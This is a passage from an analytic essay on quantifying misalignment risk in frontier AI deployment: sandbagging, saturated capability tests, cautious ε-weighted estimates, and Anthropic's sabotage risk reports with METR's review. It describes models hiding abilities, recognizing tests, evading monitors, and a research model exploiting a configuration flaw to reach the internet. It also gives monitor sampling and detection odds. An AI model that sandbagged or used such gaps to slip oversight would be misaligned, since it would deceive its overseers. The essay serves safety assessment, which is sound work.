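Even a small chance of sandbagging can push the overall estimate of s above the threshold of 0.001. Suppose developers measure s at 0.0005, but its true value is 0.4 if the model was hiding its abilities. The overall estimate stays within the threshold only if the probability that the model was hiding them is at most about 1 in 800. The developer therefore needs evidence against sandbagging that is almost as strong as the safety claim.

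### When the tests run out

Even if a model tries its best, a test that is too easy can show only that its ability is above some minimum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the score put no upper limit on its ability. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws, and in the process Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

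General measures of ability have the same problem. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. As the tasks get too easy, choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had little effect on older models but lowered the results for recent ones by up to 20%.

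A time horizon helps developers judge whether a model could carry out a long and complicated attack, though it isn't an estimate of s. With τ = 0.001, the developer needs to know the task length at which the model almost never succeeds, rather than the 50% horizon. That length is longer, so evaluators would need even harder tasks to find it, and METR doesn't have enough hard tasks to measure the 50% horizon of the best models.

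A margin for error may not last long either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra can do tasks of between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning. The upper end of the estimate is uncertain because Astra comes close to solving everything in the test. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra came out in September 2026. If a developer had used that forecast to set a margin expected to last for years, it would have lasted only months.

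Once the tests no longer set a limit on ability, the developer can still try to limit s by restricting the model's access. But somebody has to show that the restrictions would hold, usually by pointing to a red team that attacked them and failed. Red teams have advantages, because they can learn from failed attacks and may know the company's security procedures. Even so, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) warns that their failures become hard to rely on when a model's abilities are comparable to human experts', since the model may find an attack that the team didn't think of. If the developer then can't defend an upper limit on s below 1, R is 1 again and every such model fails.

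*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue in their safety cases that the model wouldn't attempt the harm even though it could succeed. Someone who assumes the model would certainly attempt the harm can't accept that argument, however good the evidence for it.

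## A cautious estimate that depends on distance from tested models

Some developers will want to give evidence about a model's intentions some weight without trusting that evidence completely. They can assume that a new model may be worse than the tested ones, by an amount that grows with its distance from them. That distance depends on how far the new model's abilities exceed those of the tested models and how much its training differs from theirs. A model no more capable than its predecessor may still be far from it if it is the first model the developer has trained to work alone for days.

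The distance weight, ε, turns this into a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of belief that the developer gives to the possibility that evidence from tested models has no bearing on the new one. If the evidence does apply, the developer uses the best estimate, p. If it doesn't, the developer assumes the worst, a propensity of 1. Weighting the two by belief gives a cautious estimate, p*:

p* = (1 − ε)p + ε

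When ε = 0, this is the best estimate, and when ε = 1, it is the maximal-propensity assumption. Values in between include the worst case but limit its influence.

The formula comes from the ε-contamination class, an idea in robust statistics. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber studied data in which a small share of the readings could be wrong in any way. James Berger and others later applied the same idea to priors. They took a probability distribution that someone mostly believes and considered every possible mixture of it with a share ε of another distribution. The probability that the model attempts harm is highest, at p*, when the other distribution makes the attempt certain. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the results converge on those of ordinary Bayesian inference as ε shrinks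 to 0. Because p* stays below 1 unless p or ε is 1, the developer avoids the belief inertia that comes with complete ignorance.

### How much doubt each deployment can bear

Here are the three deployments with a weight for each. The weights are as invented as the other numbers.

| Deployment | p | ε | p* | s | R = p* × s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | Allow |
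| B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.05 | 0.0055 | Refuse |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.21 | Refuse |

R for B is more than five times the threshold of 0.001, but better safeguards could bring it below the threshold. If they cut s from 0.05 to 0.005, R falls to about 0.00055 and the developer can deploy B. If the developer had assumed that B was certain to attempt harm (p = 1), s would have had to fall to 0.001. C benefits much less from an estimate of p below 1, because its s would still have to fall to about 0.0019, which is almost as strict as the limit when p = 1.

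Better training also makes a difference again, though a smaller one. Cutting C's p by 0.01 lowers R by 0.002, half as much as it would on the best estimate, because the developer is only half convinced that the evidence behind p applies to C.

In all three deployments, ε accounts for more than nine tenths of p*, partly because the formula sets the propensity to 1, a harsh assumption, whenever the old evidence fails to apply. If 0.1 were a fairer guess for a model about which nothing is known, p* for B would be 0.019 and R would be 0.00095, just inside the threshold. Using 1 is the cautious choice, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

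The developer can turn the calculation round and work out how large ε could be before the verdict changed. Deployment requires

s × [(1 − ε)p + ε] ≤ τ

and solving for ε gives

ε ≤ (τ/s − p) / (1 − p)

The limit on ε is about 0.099 for A and 0.010 for B. It is negative for C, so C fails even if the old evidence applies perfectly. Cutting B's s to 0.005 raises its limit to 0.19. If s is no higher than τ, the limit is at least 1, and the developer can deploy without estimating ε. A developer who assumes bad intent and measures ability follows this same rule.

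### What clean tests establish

The best estimate p has to come from somewhere, and the most direct source is a record of tests on existing models. The 3/n limit used earlier for failed attacks on safeguards applies here too. If a model attempts harm on a share r of its opportunities, the chance that it takes none of n independent ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the r that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

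(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) discuss an application to self-driving cars by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality.

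For an AI model, r is the probability of an attempt at each opportunity, and p is the probability of at least one attempt during a whole deployment. If a deployment offers 1,000 opportunities and r is 0.001, p is 63%. To show that p is only 0.001, the developer would have to show that r is about one in a million, which takes three million opportunities without an attempt.

The trials also have to be independent. If evaluators repeat ten situations 100 times each with small changes of wording, they may have closer to ten trials than 1,000, and the upper limit is then 0.26 instead of 0.003. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can greatly affect reliability calculations. Navaie (2026) adds in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers lack the base rates and stable conditions that make such numbers meaningful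 in aviation. The 3/n rule therefore limits the propensity only for models and situations like those tested, and ε has to cover other models and situations.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

The developer can't say that r has a 95% probability of being below its 95% upper limit without a prior, and few people can defend a complete one. Researchers including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem, first for systems such as the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. An assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer given the test results.

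For instance, the assessor might have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal, g, and want to show that it is below a looser limit, r. Zhao and colleagues prove that after a clean record the worst prior puts all of its weight on two values. The share θ goes on g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The rest goes just above r, because the unsafe systems that clean tests are slowest to rule out are the ones that barely miss the limit. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is

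θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is 0.0001 and the limit is 0.001. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean trials, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.5 needs about 3,300 trials, and one who starts with θ = 0.1 needs about 5,700. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce testing, but only for an assessor who already has good reason to expect the system to be safe.

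Carmakers can find such reasons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might use no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. It's hard to think of an equally well-understood part of an AI model that would justify 90% confidence in the model's dispositions.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and that mixing them up leads to unjustified optimism. A developer could easily make this mistake with R. If the developer is 95% confident that p is at most 0.001 and puts 0.001 into the formula, they ignore the other 5%. If nothing limits how bad p might be in that 5%, its average could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. This is the contamination formula with ε = 0.05, and an average that high would take B over the threshold.

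### Carrying a record over to a new version

Conservative Bayesian inference can also be applied when the tested system changes. Zhao and colleagues imagine that version A of a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough, given strong prior confidence, to show that it's as safe as a human driver. The makers then update the car to version B, and have confidence φ that B is no worse than A. If φ = 1, A's record counts fully as B's and B needs no further testing. If φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If φ = 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than twice A's total.

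Eighty per cent confidence helps so little because the worst prior puts the other 20% on the possibility that A may be almost perfect while B only just misses the limit. No number of clean miles by A counts against that possibility. The paper's formula implies that A's record alone, however long, can never raise confidence in B above about 78%. Past a certain point, more clean miles by A slightly lower confidence in B, because they fit an almost perfect A better than anything else. Similarly, even if tests of earlier models brought p down to 0, p* would still be ε.

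*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes assessors for either reusing old evidence in full or throwing it away. In its example, a car has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer, when the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. An assessor who is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse can count 1,000 clean trials from the old conditions as about 120 in the new ones.

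That is a good argument for partial credit, but the amount of credit in their example shouldn't be applied to AI. The car stays the same in the example, and they leave changes to the system itself for later work. Summer roads are also easier for reasons we understand, whereas developers can't simply assume that a more capable model is no worse than its predecessor.

### Scaling in small steps

A developer who can't measure ε can still try to keep it small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might include 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million. A regulator couldn't use the tests to justify a claim about all those flights, but the tests and other evidence about the software can support a claim about a few aircraft over the first six months. If nothing fails, that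 record supports another six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to conservative Bayesian predictions.

In August 2026, OpenAI similarly put smaller training runs before its largest one. Its safeguards also depend on capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the company thought Astra might be a Critical model, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation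 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also recommend attacking the training environment with checkpoints. These are versions of the model saved partway through a run, so they are about as close to the next version as a tested model can be.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published twelve days later, proposes that developers demonstrate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Both sort models into stages or levels, so a small change near a boundary can matter more than a large one far from it. But they share the idea behind ε, that a developer needs more evidence the further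 it goes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to explain how the company's practices align with rules such as the EU's code of practice, also includes "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments (OpenAI, 2026). A weight like ε would make explicit how much those insights count for a model that differs from the others.

Stages help only if the early ones confine the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from a Chinese technology site, describes how, on 20 September, a research model still in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident happened in the stage where s should have been lowest, so a developer that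 relies on small steps also has to check that each step is as contained as it looks.

### One large jump or ten small ones

Rearranging the formula shows what small steps can and can't do:

1 − p* = (1 − ε)(1 − p)

The left side is the developer's confidence that the model won't attempt harm. It equals the confidence that the old evidence still applies, multiplied by the confidence supported by that evidence. Over several steps, the factors multiply. C's jump has ε = 0.5, and ten steps with ε of about 0.067 each give the same result, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. If the developer learns nothing along the way, C's p* is 0.525 either way. But a developer who looks only at the distance from the latest model sees 0.067 each time and may approve every step.

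So the benefit must come from what the developer learns between steps. If a model's dispositions change for the worse at the third step, tests may reveal the change while the model is still weak enough to contain. If the developer made one large jump instead, it would first see the change in C.

This depends on the tests being able to reveal the change. At the pass rates used earlier (30% for misaligned models, 95% for aligned ones), one clean test would lower B's p* from 0.109 to about 0.037. But those pass rates come from older models, and ε represents the possibility that experience with older models doesn't apply. To be consistent, a cautious developer should treat that possibility like the perfect hiders considered earlier. Further tests can then reduce only the part of p* that comes from p, so B's estimate never falls below about 0.1. The developer needs a test whose error rates also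 hold for new models, or an independent reason to think that the dispositions carried over. Otherwise the doubt from each step remains at the next.

### A yardstick for distance

Making ε grow with distance from tested models requires a way to measure that distance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which could be used to measure differences in ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower scores are better. Pachocki also proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

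Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of OpenAI's figures, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp jumps in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at around 0.76 they began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. These gains came with a fall from 0.80 to 0.76, which is half the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so ε would be too low for the newest models if it simply rose in proportion to the fall in the score.

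Pachocki expects this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses from his essay, where he writes that nobody knows the lowest possible score and that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps as models approach it. He also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious here because a developer could completely change a model's reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for how it acts, without changing its base model's perplexity. Perplexity might help estimate the first part of distance, but the second part needs a separate measure.

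According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. A developer could still use the measure to compare its own models, which is enough for choosing its own ε.

### If the change is abrupt

The main objection is that nobody knows how to set ε. If developers compared each new model with what its predecessors had led them to expect, over n steps of similar size, and the old evidence held up every time, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on ε at about 3/n. Getting below the 0.099 limit for A would take about 30 such steps. B would require about 300, far more than the number of frontier model generations so far. The calculation also assumes that the next step resembles the previous ones.

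Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, and treat further scaling as safe while the precursors are absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this rests on unjustified assumptions. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that both appear between two evaluations. A single underlying change could also produce both at once, without warning.

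One of their examples shows how quickly a measured ability can change. In an early test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Another group then gave the model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. The model hadn't changed, so any measure of distance between models would have been zero. To reflect the improvement, the developer would have had to include the new tools in the measure.

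Barnett and Thiergart are even more pessimistic about measuring propensities. They think evaluators have no approach to it, not even a theoretical one, and that staged opportunities to misbehave can expose misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of alignment. If they're right, a developer shouldn't trust p much either, even for models it has tested.

These are good reasons to choose a large ε and to distrust anyone who projects a smooth trend, but they don't show that ε should be the same for every model. Suppose models' dispositions suddenly become much worse at some unknown level of ability. A long step is more likely to cross that level than a short one, so ε should still grow with distance. The formula also doesn't require change to be gradual, because in it the old evidence either applies or fails completely. A small ε means that a sudden change is unlikely on this step, but it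 doesn't measure how bad the change would be.

### What an arbitrary ε still achieves

Often the developer doesn't need an exact value of ε. One adviser might put ε for A at 0.01 and another at 0.08, and both would allow A. C fails even if ε is 0, so no estimate of ε would allow it. Only B is close. It is allowed only if ε is at most 0.010, and an estimate that low is hard to defend. But if engineers cut s to 0.005, advisers who put ε anywhere up to 0.19 can agree to deploy B. Paying for better safeguards may be easier than agreeing on ε, which current evidence can't settle.

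Unlike the maximal-propensity assumption, even a poorly chosen ε lets evidence about earlier models affect the verdict and gives developers a reason to improve training as well as containment, provided that ε is below 1 and no smaller for larger steps. These benefits shrink as ε approaches 1. At ε = 0.9, A would need an s of about 0.0011, hardly different from the 0.001 that it needs when p = 1. Someone who insists on such a high ε for every untested model is close to assuming the worst, and would have to explain why a long record with almost the same model should count for so little.

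Arbitrary numbers are also easy to abuse. A developer who calculates B's limit and only then sets ε to 0.009 learns nothing from the calculation. It would be better if someone with no stake in the release chose the weights before training, using a rule that applies to every model. Even without that, the formula requires anyone who wants to deploy B with its present safeguards to say they are about 99% sure that the evidence from earlier models still applies, and other people can ask them why.

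## Best estimates of misalignment risk with stated uncertainty

A developer can also estimate p and s as accurately as the evidence allows, without adjusting either for caution, and state how far off the estimates might be. It then applies caution only at the end, by setting a low threshold or requiring a wide margin below it. American nuclear regulators used to require pessimistic inputs for one important kind of accident. Since 1988 they have also accepted best estimates with stated uncertainty.

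### The American rule on loss of coolant

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the cooling water escapes, and emergency pumps have to replace it before the fuel overheats. In 1974 US regulators set limits for such an accident in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, the metal tubes that hold the fuel must stay below 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C. When operators calculated the temperature, they had to assume, under an annex called Appendix K, that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that after shutdown the fuel gave off 20% more heat than the standard of the time predicted. For some breaks, they also had to ignore emergency water that arrived while the reactor was still emptying.

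Engineers then knew little about how steam and water behave in an emptying reactor, and experiments provided much of the missing knowledge. In Idaho, researchers built a small working reactor called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test") and simulated pipe breaks in it. The United States, West Germany and Japan also tested how cores refill, using large rigs without nuclear fuel.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended the rule in 1988 but kept the temperature limit the same. It explained that Appendix K gave far more pessimistic results than the new research supported and didn't accurately describe a real accident, which could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures. Appendix K also restricted some reactors unnecessarily and made their electricity more expensive. Operators may still use it, or they may use a realistic model if they estimate the model's uncertainty and show "a high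 level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The Commission accepts 95% in its guidance.

One method that engineers later adopted is to run the model 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges each time, and compare the hottest result with the limit. The chance that all 59 results fall below the model's 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest run is at least as hot as the 95th percentile. (This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 0.05.)

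The precedent gives only limited support for best estimates, because the reactor experiments came before them. Evaluators have no experiment like LOFT for the propensities of AI models. The nearest equivalent is a model that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned, and nobody knows how closely it resembles one that becomes misaligned by accident. But even Appendix K was less extreme than assuming that p = s = 1. Its inputs were pessimistic but finite, so a better cooling system gave a lower calculated temperature, and many reactors passed.

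### Where the uncertainty goes

The best estimates for deployments A and B have so far been given without uncertainty. Suppose that for each deployment, p has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of its best estimate, and s has the same chance of being within a factor of five of its own. Suppose also that the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale.

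| Deployment | R from best estimates | Average R | 95th percentile of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.000028 | 0.00011 |
| B | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.0053 |

A passes on every measure. B passes on the best estimates but fails on the average. The average is nearly three times higher because an estimate that is ten times too low raises it more than one that is ten times too high lowers it. The developer should compare τ with the average, which is the overall probability of catastrophe. Requiring the 95th percentile to pass as well adds a margin, much as the nuclear rule does. C fails on its best estimate, so the developer doesn't need to calculate its uncertainty.

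If the developer instead took the top of both ranges for B, p would be 0.1 and s would be 0.25, so R would be 0.025. That is nearly five times the 95th percentile, because both estimates are unlikely to be too low by that much at once.

Better evidence can also change the decision without changing the best estimates. If tests narrowed both ranges for B to a factor of two, its average would fall to about 0.00057. The developer could then deploy B, unless it also required the 95th percentile to be below the threshold, because that would be slightly too high at 0.0011. The developer therefore has a reason to fund research that reduces its uncertainty. But an honest range for p is hard to find, and a developer that states a narrow range without evidence gets the same benefit.

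### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic has come closest to this method in public, though it gives its estimates in words. Its four ratings of the risk that misaligned models act in ways that contribute to a catastrophe rose over ten months:

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
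| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first report as a pilot, to practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In one test, the model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, but it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task when it reasoned in writing.

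Anthropic allowed that Opus 4 might take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated cases, and said its staff didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. It also expected models in the fairly near future to be capable of subverting many of its tests and safeguards. While METR was still reviewing the pilot, Anthropic saw warning signs of this in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which seemed to recognize when they were being tested. It left both models out of the pilot's conclusion.

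By February 2026, ruling out that a model could automate AI research had become harder and more subjective. Anthropic had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 relies partly on continuity with earlier models. Many people had used Opus 4.5, sometimes for important work, and Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if it had consistently pursued misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, so it was unlikely to differ much.

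Anthropic warned that this argument does not show that all its future models will be safe. It works only if the earlier model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite close attention from researchers. It also fails if someone has poisoned the new model's training data, or if the earlier model was misaligned but too cautious to act. Anthropic thought such a cautious misaligned model very unlikely, because it would expect less careful failures to appear first.

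### What METR accepted and disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also agreed, fully or mostly, that each of eight routes to catastrophe contributed little, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

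METR was less satisfied with the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, since models can probably tell that many of the staged situations are artificial. The assessment had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and METR thought it might have missed more. Anthropic hadn't said what kind or amount of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so it's hard to tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

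The continuity argument didn't fully persuade METR either. After seeing private information about the training, METR thought Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. METR also criticized the evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees.

Outside review can both raise and lower confidence in a risk estimate. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

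Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. How much the record should lower p depends on how likely a misaligned model was to cause a visible incident in those weeks. Suppose p was 0.01 before release. If a misaligned model had a 50% chance of causing one, a quiet period lowers p to about 0.005. If it was patient and had only a 5% chance, p falls only to 0.0095.

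A developer deciding whether to release an untested model doesn't have this evidence yet, because getting it requires taking the risk. Deploying in stages partly solves this problem. Anthropic ran Model 2 in a limited number of places with better controls before using it widely inside the company. Such a trial is safer than a public release, but fewer people can notice something odd.

### Less continuity, more risk

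Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) explicitly divided risk the same way as R = p × s. Anthropic estimated p by assessing Mythos Preview's alignment, and s by assessing its own monitoring and security.

Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet the company rated it riskier than earlier models. It was better at software and cybersecurity, and so at getting round restrictions, and staff let it work more independently, which raises s. Anthropic was also less sure about p. The gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was bigger than the gap between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave continuity less weight, much as a developer would with a larger ε. The models it had deliberately trained to misbehave were far less capable than Mythos Preview, so they were less informative about it. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview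 wouldn't attempt any of the routes to harm the company had considered.

The company also disclosed mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these mistakes posed no significant safety risk with Mythos Preview but would be unacceptable with more capable models.

### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would normally reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough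 for tests to miss. For the unknown kinds, Anthropic counts only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight routes.

For each part,

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards miss

Unlike R, this includes severity. Anthropic's ratings, in words, were as follows:

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share missed by safeguards |
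|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Known misalignment has a high probability because Anthropic has already seen it, mostly in models trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic thinks pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but is only mildly confident that safeguards would contain it.

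The total can depend mostly on the second row, as in this example with invented numbers. If a full catastrophe counts as 1, the three parts might be 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.1 for known misalignment, 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 for pervasive hidden misalignment and 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 for context-dependent misalignment. The total is about 0.00056, which is below the threshold of 0.001, and pervasive hidden misalignment accounts for nearly nine tenths of it. If the probability of pervasive hidden misalignment were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the total would be above the threshold.

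Anthropic supports its low probability for pervasive misalignment mainly with a fuller version of the continuity argument:

1. Anthropic trained earlier, less capable models in similar ways.
2. If those models had been severely and pervasively misaligned, Anthropic would have noticed.
3. It noticed nothing of the kind.
4. Mythos 5 and Model 2 are therefore probably free of it too.

It adds that misalignment would be very unlikely to appear in deployment without showing up in training, and that its tests are reasonably robust against models that recognize them. It also argues that the models it trained to be misaligned were not subtle about their misalignment, though it became less confident in that evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

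For the context-dependent kind, Anthropic relies more on its safeguards. It expects that a model would need many harmful attempts, and that monitors would review several and catch at least one. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), one monitor checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common coding tools might take an impactful action. If it caught half of the harmful attempts in its sample, each attempt would have a 12.5% chance of detection. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one would be about 93%, but a single irreversible attempt would go undetected seven times out of eight. Other monitors and security controls improve those odds, but Anthropic had noted in April that checking afterwards is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

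The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also less reassuring than it looks. As thezvi points out, a model might be misaligned only when it is confident it isn't being tested, or when it has a lot to gain. Such a model is exactly the kind people worry about, and it would count as context-dependent under Anthropic's definition.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised the rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios reports that the company was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2's abilities, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown.

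This is roughly what the best-estimate view recommends. Anthropic gave the conclusion its arguments supported, then added a margin of caution and said so, which lets readers disagree with the margin without first separating it from the estimates. Assuming the worst would have given all four reports the same result.

In the same report, Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, because for 11 months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters against biological weapons, as The Next Web describes. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the lapse shows that an estimate of s can be wrong for months because safeguards aren't running where people think they are. A stated range of uncertainty should allow for such mistakes, which tests of the safeguards won't reveal.

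### What risk is worth taking

An estimate doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Anthropic's first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) distinguished between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It concluded that the company's work passed a cost-benefit test, partly because staying at the frontier lets the company do other useful things. A critic could accept all the report's risk estimates and still reject that conclusion.

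*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper from December 2025, analyzes when people should delegate decisions to an AI. It considers how far the AI's values differ from theirs, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. To trust an AI with whatever decision comes up, people would need near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs. But they can reasonably delegate a particular kind of decision to a significantly misaligned AI if it knows more or can do more than they can.

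Here is a simple example of the trade-off. Someone chooses correctly 60% of the time, which is worth 1 each time, and an ordinary mistake is worth 0. An aligned AI would choose correctly 90% of the time, but there's a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned and will pick the worst option, at a cost of L. Delegating is worth

0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1L = 0.81 − 0.1L

which beats the person's 0.6 if L is below 2.1. If the worst available option costs 1, delegating makes sense even with this much doubt about the AI. If the AI has enough access to cause a loss of 1,000, delegating makes sense only if the chance of misalignment is below about 0.0003.

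The acceptable chance of misalignment therefore depends on what the AI can reach and how much better its choices are, unlike a fixed τ. But when the possible loss is enormous, the decision depends on small differences in p. With a loss of 1,000, it depends on whether p is 0.0001 or 0.001, and Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a probability even for Opus 4.

### Would Anthropic have noticed?

The argument from earlier models depends on whether Anthropic could have noticed serious misalignment in them. If a misaligned model could have hidden its misalignment, a clean record is weak evidence. Anthropic accepts this. One of its central claims in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. It concedes that if this claim fails, many of its other claims do too.

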